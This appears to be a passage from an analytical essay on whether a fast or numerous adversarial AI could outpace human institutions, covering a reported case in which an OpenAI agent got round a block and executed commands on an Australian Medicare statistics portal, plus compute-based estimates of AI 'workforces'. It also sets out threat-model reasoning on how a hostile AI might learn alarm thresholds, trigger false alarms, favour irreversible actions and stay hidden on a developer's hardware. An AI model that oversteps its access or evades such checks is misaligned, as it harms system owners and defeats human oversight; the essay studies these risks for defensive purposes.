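A more recent case involved an AI and a government that had no comparable safeguard. On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal company test broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site blocked the agent from certain information and the agent then found a way round this.

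Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government documents, released on 23 November, that give the fullest timeline. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then discovered it could send instructions to the Medicare server without a password, through the public page for requesting reports. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

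| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and, at 6 p.m., take the portal offline |
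| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, and nobody in the Australian government knew about the breach for the first 83. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, during a review of billions of agent runs, and then at least another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed its report to an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's staff checked once a day.

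After that, Services Australia moved faster, but one step at a time. Its staff made an initial check, looked for further evidence overnight, brought in specialists to confirm the weakness, told more executives, discussed the effects of closing the portal, and closed it. Extra staff would have made little difference to most of these steps. Closing the portal first and investigating afterwards might have helped, and would have done little harm because the site only publishes statistics.

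Later findings make the government's failure to notice the breach look more serious. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the government's investigation would examine why its own systems missed the breach.

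This case is better evidence that institutions are slow than that fast thinking gives an AI an advantage. A human intruder thinking at ordinary speed would also have had 88 days to exploit the same weakness. The agent was not hostile, and as far as OpenAI could tell, it did not keep its access. A hostile AI would have had no reason to stop at a test file, and its developer might never have found out.

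### Deciding in advance

The E-mini pause is the best example of how a slow institution can beat a fast adversary. People set the rule in advance, at their own pace, and a machine applies it. US exchanges have since added more rules of this kind. NBC Miami lists market-wide trading halts that begin when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, the first two lasting 15 minutes. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause if a contract moves by more than 3.5% within an hour overnight.

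The usual objection is that people can write rules only for moves they foresee. The number of sequences they would have to foresee grows quickly. Suppose an adversary has three plausible options at each step, and an agency assigns one person to prepare for each possible sequence. For six steps, the agency would need 3^6, or 729, people. For the 14 steps that the AI can take during the agency's 30-day decision, it would need almost 4.8 million. A large institution can use its size to make up for its slowness, but each further step triples the number of people it needs.

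A good rule avoids this by giving the same response to many sequences. The E-mini safeguard reacts identically to a panic, a faulty program and a fraud, because all three drive the price down. Rules based on harm therefore cover more unforeseen moves than rules based on a list of known tricks. But they need something that changes when harm occurs and that a machine can measure quickly. A falling price is ideal, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the Medicare portal seems to have had nothing that would raise an alarm.

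Even a good safeguard has a threshold that an adversary can learn. A rule that halts trading after a 10% fall in five minutes does not stop a 9% fall, or a 30% fall spread over an hour. A fast adversary can test many small variations to see which trigger the rule, while the institution may need months to change it. The trading halts introduced in 2010 did not prevent another episode on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange) diverged from the value of their holdings.

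False alarms limit how sensitive an automatic halt can be. Suppose that an alarm is real with probability q, that a halt would then prevent harm H, and that halting for a false alarm costs C. Halting is worthwhile if

q × H > (1 − q) × C.

If halting for a real alarm prevents a thousand times as much harm as a needless halt causes, as might be true of a five-second pause, halting is worthwhile even when only one alarm in a thousand is real. If it prevents only twice as much, as might be true when a hospital shuts down its computers, more than one alarm in three has to be real. An adversary could set off false alarms until the staff made the system less sensitive or turned it off.

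Many standing rules also rely on people to carry them out, so setting a deadline in advance doesn't help much if the work grows faster than the staff. Services Australia has 30 days by law to assess whether it must report a possible leak of personal information. An official audit, described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, found that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. The number of privacy incidents tripled in four years, to more than 11,000.

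An institution that is too slow to stop an action may still be able to undo it. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. A bank can often reverse a payment, and a court can void a contract. A fast adversary gains little from a move that the institution can reverse later, so it has reason to prefer irreversible ones, such as copying secrets, destroying records or releasing a pathogen, although the last would first require slow laboratory work.

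Speed therefore helps an adversary most in attacks on software. It rarely has to wait there, the damage may not show up in anything an institution measures, and nobody can take back what it has copied. Institutions are much safer in markets, even though trading is faster, because they can see prices at once, stop trading without much harm and cancel some of the trades.

### Telling speed apart from size

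A direct test would compare two ways of giving a model the same total amount of thinking. In some trials, a single copy would attack a replica of an agency's network at 25 times human speed. In others, 25 copies would attack it together, each at human speed. If the single copy did more damage, speed would matter apart from the total amount of thinking. Researchers would also need to vary the number of defenders. If 80 people limited the damage from the fast copy much better than 20 did, institutions could partly make up for slowness with size. Researchers should run every trial with and without automatic halts, and include attacks that the people who wrote the rules had never seen.

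Records of real incidents would also help if they showed when the harm began, when somebody noticed it, when somebody decided how to respond and when the harm stopped. In the Medicare case, by far the longest delay was in noticing. OpenAI's staff did not detect the attack on Hugging Face until 19 July, six days after it ended. Faster decisions would have changed little in either case, so at present institutions have more to gain from better detection. If they later noticed attacks at once and still lost because they decided too slowly, that would be strong evidence that speed was what mattered. The Australian government is considering whether to require companies to report security incidents involving AI, which would produce some of these records.

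## How many human workers' worth of thinking an AI could command

Running more copies of an AI or running them faster takes more computing power, so the AI's hardware limits how much total thinking it can do. We can compare that total with an institution's staff by measuring it in human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI processing that does what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies came from a forecast for 2036, but researchers have since made estimates from hardware that companies already use.

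### Counting workers by their words

In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, made one such estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that one person's day of work would take. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word.

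They estimated the daily output in two ways. The first started with OpenAI's hardware, which included the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, for running models rather than training them. Chips running a model reach only a fraction of their rated speed, and after adjusting for this, these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

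The other estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that comes to 16 trillion tokens. Customers who connect their own software to the model might add another quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. The researchers combined the two estimates and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

For people, they used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over eight hours this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, so

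19 trillion / 240,000 = about 80 million workers.

This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, while a person thinking at the assumed speed uses only 30,000 tokens in that time. An eight-hour day's work would therefore take GPT-5 0.8 million to 8 million tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by these figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

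Neither conversion is right for every task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would use while thinking. Denain and colleagues therefore combined the two and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so 7 million is a very rough estimate.

This count treats eight hours of work a day as one worker, so a copy of the AI that runs at human speed 24 hours a day counts as three. The 7 million workers therefore correspond to about 2.3 million such copies, or 230,000 copies at ten times human speed.

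### Why counting brains gives a smaller number

Some earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 operations by this gives roughly 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. The 7 million figure is about 70 times larger than 100,000, although the essay gives the difference as around 500 times.

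The two methods disagree because a brain uses far more computation per word than an AI does. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 8.4 tokens a second, so a brain would use about 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 uses between 200 and 1,200 times fewer operations per token. Much of what a brain does, such as seeing and keeping the body upright, has little to do with words and isn't needed by an AI that reads documents.

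The token method is better for tasks that models can already do, because it is based partly on work that a model has completed. The brain method might be better for an AI that could do everything a person can, if the abilities that models still lack require much more computation. Nobody knows whether they do, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain.

### Only the tasks an AI can do

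The figure of 7 million covers only tasks the AI can do, which is its most important limit. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in October 2025, because most jobs include some work that GPT-5 could not have done with any amount of computing power.

An adversarial AI can't make up for missing skills by running on more hardware. Suppose a plan to rob a bank involves ten kinds of work, and the AI can do eight of them. With 70,000 human-equivalent workers, it could finish those eight very quickly, but it would still have to find people to do the other two. An agency with 700 staff has far fewer workers, but if it has recruited sensibly, they can do every part of its job between them.

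Epoch AI expects its method to become more meaningful as AI takes on more tasks, and eventually to understate what AI can do, because some systems will do things that no person could. AI work can also cost less than human work. A software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 would do for $1 to $10, if it could do the job at all.

### The hardware in use

Developers have added a lot of hardware since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using for research, training and running models at the end of 2025. The last column of the table compares each developer's hardware with the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

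| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

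Together the five used about 38% of the total. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

Some of these figures are much better supported than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centres use, and that the chip count this implies is close to one calculated separately from its spending. The figure for Anthropic relies largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Google and Meta do not publish how much of their hardware goes to their AI laboratories, so the estimates for them involve a lot of guesswork.

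OpenAI used about half of its hardware to run models in 2025. By the end of the year, that half was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, compared with 480,000 in the October estimate, which would raise the 7 million workers to nearly 13 million. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected another year of roughly fourfold growth, which would bring the number of workers to about 50 million by the end of 2026. This assumes that newer models use as many tokens for a day's work as GPT-5 did, and as much computing per token. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

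Measuring capacity by chips' arithmetic speed may also understate its growth. Agents that work on long tasks need a lot of fast memory, which newer chips provide. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its forecast on the memory chips that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 to 2027, because the supply of fast memory limits how much AI hardware the industry can produce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable current models, or billions on efficient open ones. These are worldwide totals, and slow data centre construction could delay them. A developer with a tenth of the hardware could run 3 million to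 17 million of the more capable agents.

### A forecast of a million fast copies

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its hardware. The forecast, made in April 2025, assumes that AI will have sped up AI research enormously before the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

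If we again count each word the AI produces as worth one human word, a million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people who never stopped, or 150 million who worked eight-hour days. At 500 words a second each, the copies would produce about 58 trillion tokens a day, only three times as many as OpenAI's models were producing in 2025. If the copies instead needed as many tokens for a day's work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, they would equal between 7 million and 72 million workers.

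So the forecast is dramatic mainly because of how capable each copy would be. (A later table in the same supplement lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, which would produce less than half as much.) If Dean is right that the copies would be superintelligent, counting them as human workers understates what they could do. If models improve more slowly, a million fast copies would be a very large workforce with some of the same gaps in ability as today's models.

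### From an agency to a society

Nobody knows how much of a developer's hardware a hostile AI could use for its own purposes. If it could use 1%, it would have the equivalent of 70,000 human workers, on the October 2025 estimate. For OpenAI, 1% was then about 4,800 chips. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $84 million a year, or $1,200 per worker.

The next table compares some institutions with the full 7 million. The US agency figures are rounded from the agencies' own staff counts for around 2024. The Meta figure and the number of software engineers come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), and the figure for the world's largest employer comes from the October estimate.

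| Institution or group | People | Share of 7 million workers needed to equal it |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC (regulates futures markets) | 700 | 0.01% |
| SEC (regulates financial markets) | 5,000 | 0.07% |
| FBI (investigates federal crimes) | 38,000 | 0.5% |
| Meta | 85,000 | 1.2% |
| Internal Revenue Service (collects taxes) | 90,000 | 1.3% |
| World's largest employer | 2.1 million | 30% |
| All software engineers | 30 million | About 4 times the whole |
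| Everyone in work worldwide | About 3.6 billion | About 500 times the whole |

An AI with 70,000 workers would have 100 times as many as the CFTC, 14 times as many as the SEC and nearly twice as many as the FBI. It would have slightly fewer than Meta or the tax authority, and one for every 50,000 working people worldwide. But across Epoch AI's 90% interval, 1% could mean anywhere from 4,000 workers, fewer than the SEC has, to 3 million, more than any employer has. This uncertainty greatly changes when an AI would match each institution's headcount, but not the order in which it would match them.

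Markets are harder to compare with an AI in this way because they have no staff. Hayek's tin example involves tens of thousands of people, no more than the 70,000 workers, so an AI might soon match a single market in headcount. But it still would not know what those people know about their own warehouses, ships and customers. All the markets in a modern economy together also involve many millions of people. An AI would therefore probably take much longer to match the information that markets bring together than to match the thinking of an agency that works mainly from documents.

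We can estimate how long it would take to get from an agency to a society. The world's workforce is about 720,000 times as large as the SEC. If the adversary's capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the time it needs to grow from one to the other is

ln(720,000) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4 times a year, which gives 11 years. It also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. An AI with a fixed budget that benefited fully from this fall would need a little over five years. Both trends may slow, since companies were already on course in 2026 to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. Even on the faster trend, an AI could match a large agency several years before it could match society as a whole.

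If an AI ran as many copies of itself as an agency has staff, either side could still have the advantage. The agency has to spread its staff over many targets, which favours the AI, but poor coordination would waste some of the copies' work. The agency can also ask other agencies for help, so the AI might have to deal with several at once.

### Control of the hardware

People decide how much of the hardware an AI gets, and they can take it away. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A government that wanted to find and shut down an AI's machines would therefore need to deal with only a few large owners, though an AI that needed only 4,800 chips could perhaps rent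 them from smaller owners.

At the end of 2025, the rest of the world had more than 3,000 times as much AI hardware as those 4,800 chips, and institutions could in principle use some of it against the AI. But the leading developers' share is growing. In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's total and quadruple their hardware every year, while the total, including theirs, triples. They would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If that happened, institutions would have much less hardware to use against an AI that gained control of one developer's machines.

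### Reliable copies

Unreliable copies reduce the count in two ways. The first is wasted work. A copy that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). If failures are obvious and harmless, the AI can try again, and will need about 2.8 attempts for each success. Its 70,000 workers would then do the work of about 25,000.

The other is that some mistakes expose the plan. Suppose that each worker has a one in 10,000 chance each day of doing something that gives it away. A group of ten could expect to go undetected for years, but 70,000 workers would make seven such mistakes a day on average. An AI whose copies were this unreliable would have to give up most of its advantage in numbers to stay hidden. An AI that no longer needed to hide would not face this limit.

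### The AI on the other side

An agency that runs AI of its own has more than its human staff to rely on. Let W be the number of human-equivalent workers that a developer's hardware could supply, a the share of it that the adversary uses, b the amount that the agency uses, as a fraction of the same total, and N the agency's own staff. If the two sides' systems are equally good, the adversary has more workers when

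W × a > N + W × b.

With W at 7 million, a at 1% and N at 5,000, the SEC would need another 65,000 workers to match the other side, so b would have to be 0.93%. If W rose to 50 million, b would have to be 0.99%. With enough hardware, the human staff hardly affect the total, and the side with more AI has more workers. People would still matter for tasks that AI can't do and for deciding what to do with the results.

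Those 65,000 extra workers might cost an agency much more than they would cost the adversary, because an AI that had stolen its own model and rented chips would pay only for the chips. Customers paid $1 to $10 for an hour's worth of work from GPT-5. At that price, the SEC would pay between $130 million and $1.3 billion for 250 working days, out of an annual budget of about $2 billion. It could afford the lower figure fairly easily, but the higher one would take most of its budget. Prices are falling quickly, however, so an agency that could not afford this one year might be able to the next.

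### Missing measurements

The weakest part of the estimate is the number of tokens a day's work takes. Epoch AI's figures come from software tasks and a model from 2025. For this comparison, we would need to know how many tokens current models use to find a flaw in a bank's network, trace a payment through several countries or check a company's accounts, and how much of each job they cannot do at all. The answers might differ between attack and defence, in which case each side would need its own estimate of the number of workers.

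There also seems to be no good public evidence of how much hardware an AI could use before anyone noticed. Developers could find out by having a test team run unauthorised work on 0.1%, 1% and 5% of their machines and recording how long staff took to detect it. If staff usually detected the work on 0.1% of machines within an hour, an AI would have trouble keeping the equivalent of 70,000 human workers running on its developer's machines. Companies that rent out chips could run the same test with fake customers.

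Estimates of developers' hardware are improving, but there is no comparable count of the AI that regulators, courts and police forces run. To estimate b, a survey would have to record how many tokens these institutions use in investigations and how old their models are.
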